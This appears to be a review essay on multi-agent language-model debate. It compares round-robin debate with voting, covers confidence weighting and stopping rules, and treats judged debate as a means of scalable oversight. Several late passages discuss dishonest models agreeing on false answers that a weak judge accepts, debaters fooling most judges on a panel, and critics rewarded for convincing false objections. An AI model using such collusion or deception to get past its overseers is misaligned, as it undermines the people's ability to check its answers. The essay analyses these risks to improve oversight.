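A plain vote gives a hesitant agent as much say as a certain one. ReConcile, a 2024 method, asks each agent how confident it is and weights the votes accordingly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) expresses its rule as choosing the answer y with the largest value of:

Σᵢ w(cᵢ) × 1[vᵢ = y]

Here vᵢ is agent i's answer, cᵢ is its stated confidence, and w adjusts for differences in the scales models use. The last term is 1 if the agent chose y and 0 if it did not. If two agents choose A with weights of 0.4 each and a third chooses B with a weight of 0.9, B wins by 0.9 to 0.8, although A would have won a plain vote. Confidence can also affect the discussion before the vote, as in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which models agents that weight each peer's answer by its confidence when they update their own.

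Both approaches depend on the quality of the confidence scores. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that raw scores often failed to show which of two disagreeing models knew more. In a debate between GPT-4o-mini and a Phi model on MMLU, adjusting the scores to match the models' actual accuracy raised the final result from 80.1 to 83.5 percent. This adjustment requires a set of questions with known answers.

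### When to stop

Most experiments fix the number of rounds in advance, and a few rounds seem to be enough. In a pilot study on 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that agreement and accuracy had largely leveled off by round 4. When Wang and colleagues cut their random-peer debates from 14 rounds to 3, average token use fell from about 57,000 to 12,000 per question, while accuracy rose slightly from 76.9 to 77.3 percent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the short debates were slightly more accurate on all three tasks tested. With GPT-4.1, however, stopping early lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 96.0 to 91.3 percent.

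An alternative is to stop when the discussion has settled. Wang and colleagues calculate an uncertainty score for each round:

U = H / (2 log n) + (number of agents that changed their answer) / (2n)

H is the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when all n agents agree and log n when they all differ. U therefore runs from 0 to 1, with disagreement and recent changes each contributing up to half. The debate stops once the majority answer has stayed the same and U has stayed below one third for two updates in a row. For example, if six of eight agents answer A, two answer B, and one of the eight has just switched, U is about 0.2, which is below the threshold. This rule did no better than always stopping after round 3, and it used about 50% more tokens.

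*HCP-MAD* (2026) pairs two different models and ends their discussion when they agree or keep swapping answers. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses another model to score how closely the agents' positions match, then applies a statistical test to decide whether to continue. The paper calls this model a judge, but the model only measures agreement and doesn't decide which answer is right. All these rules would end a debate promptly if every agent agreed on the same wrong answer.

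### How the group settles on an answer

Motger and colleagues found that 97 of the 151 approaches specify a method for reaching the final answer.

| Method | Share of the 97 approaches |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% |
| Consensus: agents continue until all agree, usually up to a limit | 20.6% |
| A judge evaluates the arguments | 13.4% |
| Scoring or ranking the answers | 10.3% |
| Weighted vote | 5.2% |
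| Average of numerical answers | 4.1% |

Majority vote is the most common way to produce the final answer. Approaches that rely on a judge's evaluation instead do not follow the round-robin form at all.

### No reward for finding a mistake

In round-robin debate, no outside party rules on the answer, and nobody has to decide whether an objection is sound. An agent may point out another's mistake while explaining its own answer, but agents are neither rewarded for exposing errors nor penalized for repeating them. Any correction depends on habits the models acquired in earlier training.

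Liu and colleagues train a model for this kind of discussion, but they reward it for correct answers rather than for winning. They have the model write several solutions to a math problem, then show it two of them, for example one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model then writes a new solution, which earns +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is not. It can earn the full reward without mentioning the flaw in the solution it rejects. The method also needs an answer key to assign the rewards, whereas judged debate is meant for tasks that have none.

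## Whether discussion adds anything to the vote

Round-robin debate could improve accuracy both by collecting several answers and by letting the agents discuss them. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers compare debate with a vote among agents who never read each other's answers. In the main tests of the original experiments, debate beat this vote by 4 to 9 points, but later comparisons have often found no advantage.

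### What a vote achieves alone

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the agents already have. If each agent is independently right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8 percent of the time with three agents and 75 percent with eleven. If each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, those figures fall to 35.2 and 25 percent.

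When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can help even if each agent is usually wrong. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 percent of the time. Three such agents, breaking ties at random, pick the right answer 44.8 percent of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved more generally that if the right answer is even slightly more likely than any other, a large enough group of independent voters will almost certainly choose it.

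### When agents make the same mistakes

These calculations assume the agents make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that three agents, each right 60 percent of the time, give identical replies to half the questions and answer the rest independently. Their majority is right 62.4 percent of the time, so half the benefit of voting disappears.

Agents can also err together because some questions mislead all of them. For example, each agent might be right 75 percent of the time on three quarters of the questions and 15 percent on the rest, which is still 60 percent overall. Adding voters makes the team nearly perfect on the first group and nearly always wrong on the second, so its accuracy levels off at about 75 percent.

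In *The Cost of Consensus*, real models in teams of ten made mistakes that were far from independent. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent solved 25.6 percent of the problems in GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with unusually large numbers. If ten such agents had made independent mistakes, at least one would have been right on 95 percent of the problems. Before any discussion, at least one was right on only 39.7 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 89 percent, but the actual figure was 45.3 percent.

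Mixing different models may not help much. On MMLU-Hard, a set of hard four-option exam questions, at least one of ten Qwen agents started with the right answer on 75.3 percent of questions. Ten agents guessing at random would include a right answer on about 94 percent. Replacing five of the Qwen agents with Llama agents left the figure almost unchanged at 74.7 percent, while making an all-Qwen team's replies more random raised the figure to 80.3 percent. These tests used only 100 questions and small models, but they suggest that different models can get many of the same questions wrong.

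### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also modeled the discussion mathematically. Each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about how to divide belief among the answers. The agent randomly draws a division from this distribution, then draws its answer according to that division. After each round, the agent reads all the replies, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

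Suppose three identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each believes the right answer with probability 60 percent. After one exchange, their belief depends on how many of them happened to answer correctly:

| Right replies out of three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
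| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60 percent. This holds in general. If an agent has belief p and total weight W and reads n replies, it can expect p × n of them to be right, so:

expected new belief = (pW + pn) / (W + n) = p

A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. Its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. A standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where any one bet can win or lose but the average change is zero.

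The theorem is about each agent's belief, and the vote can still become slightly less accurate after the exchange. In the example, the vote's accuracy falls from 64.8 percent before the exchange to 64.2 percent after it. Each agent is as accurate as before, but because they have all read the same replies, they are more likely to be right or wrong together.

The result holds only if each agent has the same belief, on average, as the agents whose replies it reads. This is true if identical agents all read each other, but it can fail if each agent reads only some of the others. If the agents start with different beliefs, individual agents can gain or lose accuracy on average. The team's combined belief still does not change on average if all the agents read each other and have the same total weight.

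The model's most important assumption is that agents only count replies. A careful proof counts the same as a lucky guess, and no agent ever notices a mistake in another's reasoning. The theorem therefore shows only that discussion is useless on average if agents treat each other's arguments as votes.

Liu and colleagues, who trained agents for this kind of discussion, extended the model to include each agent's own critique of the replies it reads. Suppose that, in the example above, an agent's critique also adds a total weight of 2. A critique that repeated the agent's current belief would put 1.2 of this on the right answer. If the critique puts 1.6 there instead, the agent's expected belief rises from 60 to 64 percent. The gains shrink because the total weight grows with every round, so the same critique changes the belief less.

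### Experiments with and without discussion

Choi and colleagues tested teams of five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, math word problems, medicine, logic and common sense. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single agent averaged 62.0 percent, a vote among five first answers 72.4 percent, and the best version of debate 69.9 percent. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 72.1, 76.9 and 73.8 percent. The debates also required more computation because they added at least two rounds of replies to the first answers.

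The vote's lead with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 percent and debate 76 percent. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4 percent and the vote 73.2 percent. With Llama, the vote still leads by about 2 points when arithmetic is left out. Larger models gave similar results. A vote among Qwen2.5-32B agents scored 94.3 percent on math word problems, and debate scored 94.0 percent. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within 2 points of each other on four benchmarks.

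The martingale theory predicts that the average accuracy of individual agents will stay level from round to round. It mostly did over five rounds, although Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81.4 percent of the time, but the series for debating agents begins at 54.0 percent. This suggests that the reported rounds begin only after the agents had read each other's first answers. If so, the first exchange greatly reduced accuracy, which the theory does not predict.

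How answers are extracted from the agents' responses can reverse the comparison between debate and voting. When Choi and colleagues told agents to state their final answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate on math word problems by 94.0 to 88.7 percent. With the extraction rules from the original experiments, which can miss a correct answer, debate won by 75.3 to 67.0 percent. The researchers suspect that such errors account for part of debate's earlier success.

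They also tried to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. In one variant, an agent kept its answer whenever that answer matched the majority of the previous round. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds of discussion from 73.3 to about 76 percent, still slightly below the simple vote. If agents had never abandoned a correct answer, the average would have been above 80 percent, but enforcing that rule requires knowing which answers are correct.

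### Reading others or revising alone

Debate gives agents both more attempts at a question and access to other agents' opinions. A fair test of whether the opinions help must therefore give agents that debate and agents that don't the same number of attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models working alone struggle to correct their own reasoning, and system designers often hoped that comments from other agents would solve this problem.

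*The Cost of Consensus*, published in May 2026, tested whether discussion adds anything to the vote, using teams of ten agents that each answered three times and then voted. In one condition, the agents read each other's replies between attempts. In another, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third, they read other agents' work on unrelated problems, to check whether any change came just from having more text in the prompt.

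| Task | Model | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

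Teams whose members revised alone did better than debating teams in all six comparisons, though both differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens.

The Qwen result on GSM-Hard shows why debate should be compared with a method that gets the same number of attempts. At least one of the ten agents' first answers was correct on only 39.7 percent of problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. Debate reached 58.8 percent, but agents revising alone reached 61.0 percent, so the gain does not show that discussion helped. The extra rounds may have helped because the prompt limited each reply to four lines. A single agent's score rose from 25.6 to 43.5 percent when it was given a much higher limit and told to check its work.

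Length limits can also make discussion look worse than it is. In an earlier run of MMLU-Hard with a 350-token limit, 82.2 percent of the debating Ministral agents' replies hit the limit before giving a final answer, and debate scored 26.3 points lower than revising alone. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the difference to 3.3 points.

### How discussion loses right answers

*The Cost of Consensus* describes three ways a debate can fail: agents conform to the majority, the discussion disrupts correct reasoning, or the final vote discards a correct answer that an agent still holds.

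The main evidence for conformity is that, on MMLU-Hard, 85.5 percent of Qwen agents finished with the answer that had been most common among their peers in the previous round. This measure appears to include agents who had already chosen that answer, so it overstates how many switched to match their peers. Comparing debating teams with teams whose members revised alone gives a better estimate. By the last round, an average of 90.1 percent of a debating team agreed on one answer, compared with 81.7 percent of a team whose members revised alone. Discussion therefore raised agreement by about 8 points, while the debating teams were 6 points less accurate.

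A larger model was no more resistant. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, agreement reached 96.5 percent, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate scored 58.6 percent, lower than the 63.0 percent for revising alone.

Ministral failed differently on GSM-Hard. Agents that had a correct answer abandoned it 70.0 percent of the time after reading their peers' responses, while agents with a wrong answer corrected it only 10.7 percent of the time. Agreement was lower in teams that debated than in teams that revised alone, so the agents were not simply following the majority. The additional text seems to have disrupted their reasoning. Of the 100 cases in which revising alone succeeded and debate failed, 56 had begun with a correct majority.

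On MMLU-Hard, discussion did not help the team of Qwen agents, even though agents corrected 18.9 percent of wrong answers and abandoned 12.9 percent of right ones. *The Cost of Consensus* treats this as a gain for individual agents that the vote then wasted, but the two percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If 60 of 100 agents are right, about 8 of them will switch to a wrong answer, and about 8 of the other 40 will switch to the right one. Average accuracy would then stay about the same, so there would be no gain for the vote to waste.

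The evidence that votes discard correct answers also needs careful interpretation. After debate on MMLU-Hard, at least one Llama agent held the right answer on 69.3 percent of questions, but the team chose it on only 45.0 percent. When the agents revised alone, the difference was larger, at 89.3 versus 47.7 percent. With ten agents and four options, at least one agent will often pick the right answer by luck, and a vote can't identify which one. Discussion narrows the difference mainly by removing minority answers, including correct ones.

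Wynn and colleagues studied discussion among agents that differ in ability. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each team's votes before and after two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, discussion made all ten teams less accurate, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU, it hurt seven teams and helped three. On grade-school math, it helped six and hurt four.

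More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. A correct agent was most likely to switch when no other agent agreed with it. Switching is reasonable in that position, because an agent that stands alone is often wrong, but it only reproduces the result of the vote. Discussion can improve on the vote only if an outnumbered agent with a good argument sometimes keeps its answer and persuades the others.

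Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. This did not make correct agents significantly less likely to switch answers, and in many cases they switched more often.

A team can improve through discussion and still not be worth using. Discussion raised the MMLU score of the team with one agent of each kind from 57.8 to 63.4 percent, the largest gain in the study, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent.

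### When discussion helps

Discussion seems most useful when a vote has no clear winner. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compares a single answer, a vote among three answers and a debate between two agents, each limited to 960 generated tokens per question. A moderator gives the final verdict in the debate, so it is not a pure round-robin. The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on math word problems and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

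Debate was the best method in only one of the four combinations of model and task, Llama on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.7 percent and the vote 40.3 percent. This lead came entirely from questions where the three voters gave three different answers. On those, debate got 14 more questions right than the vote, raising accuracy from 16 to 35 percent, while on the rest it got 4 fewer right. When all three voters agreed, the vote scored 52 percent and debate 51 percent. Debate also raised Ministral's accuracy when all three votes differed, from 19 to 25 percent. Although the two methods had equal token limits, a typical debate on MuSiQue used 422 to 518 tokens, while a typical vote used 26 to 117.

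These results suggest voting first and starting a debate only if all the answers differ. On MuSiQue, this rule scored 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than the best single method for the two models, but the differences could be due to chance. The rule also skips many useful debates. Debate corrected Llama's vote on 47 questions, but only 16 of them had three different answers. On another 17, all three voters had agreed on a wrong answer, so nothing in the vote indicated a problem.

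Starting with more varied answers can make a discussion more useful. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes a method that generates ten answers and starts the debate with five chosen to be as different as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79.2 to 91.0 percent. Across two models and eight test sets, debates that started this way beat an ordinary vote in 11 of 16 comparisons.

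Selecting for variety brings more unusual answers into the debate, and unusual answers are often wrong. The agents still have to recognize the right one. In ordinary debates, the number of different starting answers had almost no correlation with how much the debate improved accuracy (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

Stated confidence can also help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves, based on the model of Choi and colleagues, that the expected belief in the right answer rises if replies count in proportion to their confidence and confident answers are more often correct. For example, suppose 60 percent of replies are right, and average confidence is 8 out of 10 for right replies and 6 for wrong ones. The right answer then receives two thirds of the added weight instead of 60 percent.

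Untrained models rarely provide such a useful signal. In the first round on GSM-Hard, the Qwen agents in *The Cost of Consensus* reported an average confidence of 99.1 out of 100 when right and 97.6 when wrong. Weighting replies by these scores would raise the right answer's share only from 60 to 60.4 percent.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* used reinforcement learning to teach models to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. Debate with this training and varied starting answers beat the ordinary vote in all 16 comparisons. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic, for instance, was 61.9 percent with debate and 54.8 percent with the vote. But the debating agents had received extra training, started from ten generated answers and taken part in several rounds, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from discussion.

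Liu and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because they report results for both voting and debate with the same trained model. The model's training on conflicting solutions rewarded correct answers rather than agreement. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition math problems for five agents based on Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Vote on first answers | After one round of discussion |
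|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on math problems | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Training that included conflicting solutions | 56.7% | 61.6% |

This is good evidence that agents can learn to gain from discussion. It does not show that discussion is the best use of the extra replies, because the debate used ten replies and the vote only five. On the three hardest sets, the researchers also took votes among 32 answers from the same trained model, and these votes scored higher than the debate on all three. On the 2024 AIME, a US math competition, the vote scored 43.4 percent and the debate 37.9 percent. A vote among ten answers would be the fairest comparison.

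Even for trained agents, the benefit of discussion tends to peak after a few rounds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to each new critique having less effect than the last and to agents' errors becoming more alike as they read the same replies.

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that do not reason at length before answering. *The Cost of Consensus* includes a small test of Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, which does. On 100 MMLU-Hard questions, a vote among ten first answers scored 86 percent, revising alone scored 87 percent and debate scored 90 percent. The agents rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they usually moved from wrong to right. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72 percent, one point below the vote. A useful test of frontier models would need harder questions, since GPT-5.6 Luna agents already answer grade-school problems almost perfectly.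 It would also need to compare debate with a vote among the same number of independent answers.

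## Procedures that combine discussion and a judge

Some procedures end a cooperative discussion with a judge's ruling, and others let opposed debaters change their answers. Motger and colleagues found this variety in the earliest papers on multi-agent debate. Du and colleagues wanted agents to agree on an answer, while *ChatEval* (2023) did not require agreement. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), Liang and colleagues put a judge in charge of two opposed debaters.

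Three questions help to place such a procedure:

- Is the judge weaker or less informed than the debaters?
- Does anyone have instructions or a reward for exposing errors?
- Does the verdict serve to supervise the debaters?

The answer to all three questions is yes for judged debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, and no for the original round-robin method. The answers are mixed for the procedures in between.

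### Opposed debaters in search of a better answer

Liang and colleagues found that self-reflection, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, produced no new ideas once the model was confident, even if the answer was wrong. They wanted to fix this weakness, which an opponent could do by supplying the missing ideas.

In their method, an affirmative debater answers first. A negative debater, prompted to disagree, then gives its reasons and its own answer. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced the correct solution. If the judge has not found one after three rounds, it extracts a final answer from the transcript.

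One test question asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its circumference. Dividing the larger circumference by the smaller gives 3, which is wrong because the small circle also makes one turn by traveling around the large one. The negative debater points this out, and the judge accepts the correct answer, 4. On 200 arithmetic questions with similar traps, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 percent alone, 29.5 percent with a majority vote among several answers and 37.0 percent with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0 percent alone.

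Elasky and colleagues cite both this method and that of Du and colleagues as examples of round-robin discussion and majority voting. That description fits the mechanics here only loosely, because the debaters have opposed roles and a judge decides the answer without a vote. Grouping the two methods by purpose is fair, because the judge's verdict only selects an answer and is not used to train or check the debaters.

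The judge is usually at least as strong as the debaters. Liang and colleagues recommend using the same model for the judge and both debaters, or a judge that differs from both debaters. When GPT-4 was the judge, it chose GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's more often than not, and they suspected favoritism. GPT-4 was also the better model, so some of this preference may have been deserved.

The paper also tests a weaker judge on Chinese-to-English translation, with people rating the translations from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.42 when it translated alone. Debates between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 3.69 with GPT-3.5 as judge, but only 3.47 with the weaker model Vicuna-13B. Most of the benefit therefore disappeared when the judge was weaker than the debaters, which is the situation that matters for scalable oversight.

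The negative debater is told to find fault, mainly to keep the discussion from settling too early. Prompting debaters to disagree on every point produced worse translations than milder instructions did. Liang and colleagues suspected that such debates became more about winning than about finding the truth. Judged debate, by contrast, relies on debaters trying to win.

### A team of graders

In *ChatEval*, the judges hold the discussion instead of the debaters. Several models discuss answers that other models have written and score them. Their scores matched human assessments better than a single model's did, as long as the judges had different personas. Giving them all the same role description could make the scores worse.

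No participant in this procedure argues before a weaker judge or tries to win a verdict. The scores could help supervise the models that wrote the answers, but not the referees. If the referees share a bias, no participant has an incentive to expose it.

### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang and colleagues proposed Disagreement Resolution in 2026 as an alternative to debate. It keeps the weak judge but removes the competition. It is modeled on human mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it.

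Two expert models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Each then states its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

The experiments used two pairs of experts and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, with difficult questions from three expert-level tests. In the comparison with separate consultants, each expert wrote its arguments without seeing the other's. The table shows average accuracy.

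| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The overall lead is 12.9 points over standard debate but only 5.1 over two separate consultants. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge did better with separate consultants.

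The researchers kept only the 620 questions on which the experts disagreed and exactly one of them was right, so picking one of the two answers at random would be right half the time, about as often as the judge was after a standard debate. Always choosing the better expert's answer would beat every procedure on average, but a judge might not know which expert was better.

Jiang and colleagues also used a sample in which each expert was right about half the time, to check that the stronger expert was not simply prevailing. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and test, averaging about 59 percent accuracy against 42 percent. This is good evidence that the discussion itself helped the experts find the right answer. But neither sample includes questions on which both experts start with the same wrong answer. Disagreement Resolution can't help with these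 because the experts don't disagree, whereas a critic rewarded for finding errors would still have a reason to look for them.

A formula from the paper helps explain why the judge's ability matters so little. Let T be the probability that both experts finish with the right answer, D the probability that they still disagree, and q the probability that the judge then picks the right side. Leaving out small error terms:

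accuracy ≈ T + q × D

In standard debate nobody may switch, so T is 0, D is 1 and accuracy depends entirely on q, which is close to one half for a very weak judge. In Disagreement Resolution, the experts reached agreement at least 96 percent of the time, so the judge had almost nothing left to decide.

Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as a verifier of the consensus, but it seems to have done little checking. As judge, GPT-4o-mini adopted the experts' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy implies that in at least 215 of 619 discussions, more than a third, the experts agreed on a wrong answer and the judge accepted it. Jiang and colleagues call a false consensus an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on AI.

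The experts also did not always agree because one had persuaded the other with a good argument. GPT-4o adopted its partner's answer in 86 percent of its moves, and more than two fifths of those switches were from right to wrong. Researchers have found similar conformity in round-robin debate.

Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, it was 6.3 points ahead for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. A capable judge can apparently learn something from a dispute that the experts would otherwise have settled themselves.

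The most important limitation for oversight is the assumption that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues argue that a dishonest model would threaten debate and Disagreement Resolution about equally. This seems too generous to their method, because judged debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing a lie. In Disagreement Resolution, two models that both prefer a false answer can agree on it, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini will probably accept it.

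The procedure takes its weak judge and its purpose from judged debate, but its discussion works much like a round-robin between two agents. All the experiments used models that had already been trained. If developers trained models by rewarding them for reaching a consensus that the judge accepted, the models might learn to agree more readily instead of reasoning better.

### Collaborative error detection

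In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had two models collaborate to find errors in responses by a third, GPT-4. Each model decided whether a response contained an error, and if the two disagreed, they discussed it before a judge. They were instructed to add missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A tool checked their quotations.

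The researchers compared this with a competitive debate, in which each side had to defend an assigned verdict, and with a consensus-seeking discussion based on the method of Du and colleagues. They measured performance with F2, which gives more weight to recall (here, the share of errors found) than to precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as debaters, average F2 over ten runs was 83.5 for collaboration, 82.1 for consensus-seeking and 62.1 for competition. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. Collaboration between GPT-4o-mini and the weaker Mistral Small scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

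F2 suits tasks where missing an error does serious harm, but it penalizes false alarms only lightly. If 60 percent of responses contained errors, a detector that flagged every response would have an F2 of 88. A small gain in F2 is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment than a gain in macro-F1.

The poor result for competition is also weak evidence against judged debate. The judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so the experiment did not test whether a weaker judge could oversee stronger models. The competitive debaters also had to argue opposite sides even when they had initially agreed on the verdict. Skipping the debate in those cases raised the competitive score, but it stayed below the collaborative score.

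Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on cheap talk, a type of game in which players exchange messages that don't directly affect their payoffs. If the judge expects both debaters to say whatever might win, it may ignore them, which leaves them no reason to be informative. The judge then learns nothing from the transcript, so competition alone does not guarantee improvement. The researchers note that this is a worst case, compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped.

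They also derive a ranking that puts collaboration first and competition last. However, they evaluate competition by its worst outcome for the judge and the other two methods by their best. They define collaborative debaters as wanting to give the judge useful information, so the ranking shows the value of having such debaters, but not how to train them. Their model also includes little about the checkable final step in the original argument for judged debate.

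In this procedure, the debaters look for errors in GPT-4's responses rather than their own. An overseer could use their verdict to supervise GPT-4, but not to check the debaters themselves. The method looks useful as an aid to grading when the two debaters are about equally capable, though an overseer would still need some other reason to trust them.

### When a critic may agree

Elasky and colleagues used a weaker judge and intended to use its verdicts as training labels, so their method has two of the main features of judged debate. But their critic may endorse the proposer's answer, and they describe it as "closer to a verifier than an advocate". In the earlier open debate format of Kenton and colleagues, one debater could choose its answer, but the other had to argue against that answer.

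In an online discussion of the paper, a researcher who had worked on zero-sum debate objected that the procedure was a grader with some scaffolding (extra steps that help a model mark an answer) rather than adversarial debate. The critic reasons about the solution before taking a side, and both debaters can then read that reasoning. The researcher thought the purpose of work on scalable oversight was to test the adversarial setting, even if open consultancy was a more realistic baseline.

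The authors accepted that their format was not adversarial and described it as collaborative. They said they wanted to train models in both this format and the zero-sum one. In their proposed training scheme, when the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither receives anything.

The objection matters more for training than for the existing results. A judge can benefit from an honest second opinion whatever the procedure is called, and the measured gains show that it sometimes does. But the critics in those experiments were never rewarded for winning, so the gains may not carry over to critics trained to win.

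Rewards could also determine whether a critic that is allowed to agree still does so after training. In the zero-sum experiment by Kenton and colleagues in 2026, a critic that was allowed to concede soon stopped conceding, because it never gained any reward by doing so. The proposed scheme would change this. Suppose the winner of a disagreement gains 1 point and the loser loses 1 point. A critic with probability w of winning then expects 2w − 1 points from objecting. A critic that believes the answer is right earns 0 by agreeing, so it should object only if its chance of winning is above one half.

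This would discourage hopeless objections, but a model would still gain from raising a false objection that usually convinces the judge. Applying the joint penalty is also difficult because someone has to discover that both models are wrong, which requires an answer key or a judge able to overrule two stronger models that agree. The scheme may therefore be easier to use on programming problems with test cases than on the tasks where developers most need oversight.

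### Panels of judges

A judged debate can be decided by a vote among a panel of judges who take no part in the debate. This differs from round-robin debate, where the agents vote on their own answers, so a false answer wins if most of them hold it. Two opposed debaters could not decide a judged debate by voting themselves, because they would always tie.

A panel's vote can also make the verdict more reliable and so improve the reward signal for the debaters. But a majority vote amplifies whatever tendency the voters have, so a larger panel helps a debater that can fool most of the judges. Averaging repeated votes from one judge model, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight, can reduce random variation but not a bias that affects every vote.

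Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel in October 2026. For the two voting methods, they grouped verdicts that people had given individually. Weighted voting gives more weight to the verdicts of confident judges. In the deliberation experiments, people gave a verdict and then discussed the debate with either other people or two AI models.

| Human panels | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
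|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | — |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | — |
| Deliberation with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Deliberation with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The first two rows show the accuracy of group decisions, and the others show the accuracy of individuals. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 points under both majority and weighted voting, but much of that rise came from the debate rather than from combining verdicts. In the pooled sample of individual judges, 61.3 percent of verdicts after the debate were correct, only about 1 point below the majority vote and 4 points below the weighted vote. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups, which would mean that weighted voting was correct in just two more groups than majority voting.

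Talking to other people after the debate added nothing, and the small rise after talking to AI models was not statistically significant. Human judges seem to have gained most of what they could from reading the arguments.

Each AI panel included some judges with an implanted true belief and others with an implanted false one. Each side had the majority in half the panels, which kept initial accuracy near 50 percent. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 50.5 percent before the debate to 53.8 percent after it, which was not significant. Panels of seven judges reached 56.3 percent, not significantly better than panels of three.

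Requiring the three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during deliberation. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for those in the majority. Agents in round-robin debate face the same pressure to conform. Judges who vote independently after a debate avoid this pressure, although they have all read the same arguments.

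Deliberation did help panels of seven judges with different models and personas, whose accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In these panels, judges in the minority corrected a wrong answer 27.8 percent of the time and abandoned a right one 11.1 percent of the time. In panels of seven identical models, they corrected a wrong answer only 8.6 percent of the time and abandoned a right one 16.5 percent of the time. Because the researchers varied models and personas together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also did not test a vote by a diverse panel without deliberation, so it is unclear whether such judges need to deliberate.

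## What goes wrong when one procedure replaces the other

Because both procedures are called debate, a developer might choose the wrong one, using round-robin debate to supervise models or judge-mediated debate to find the most accurate answer.

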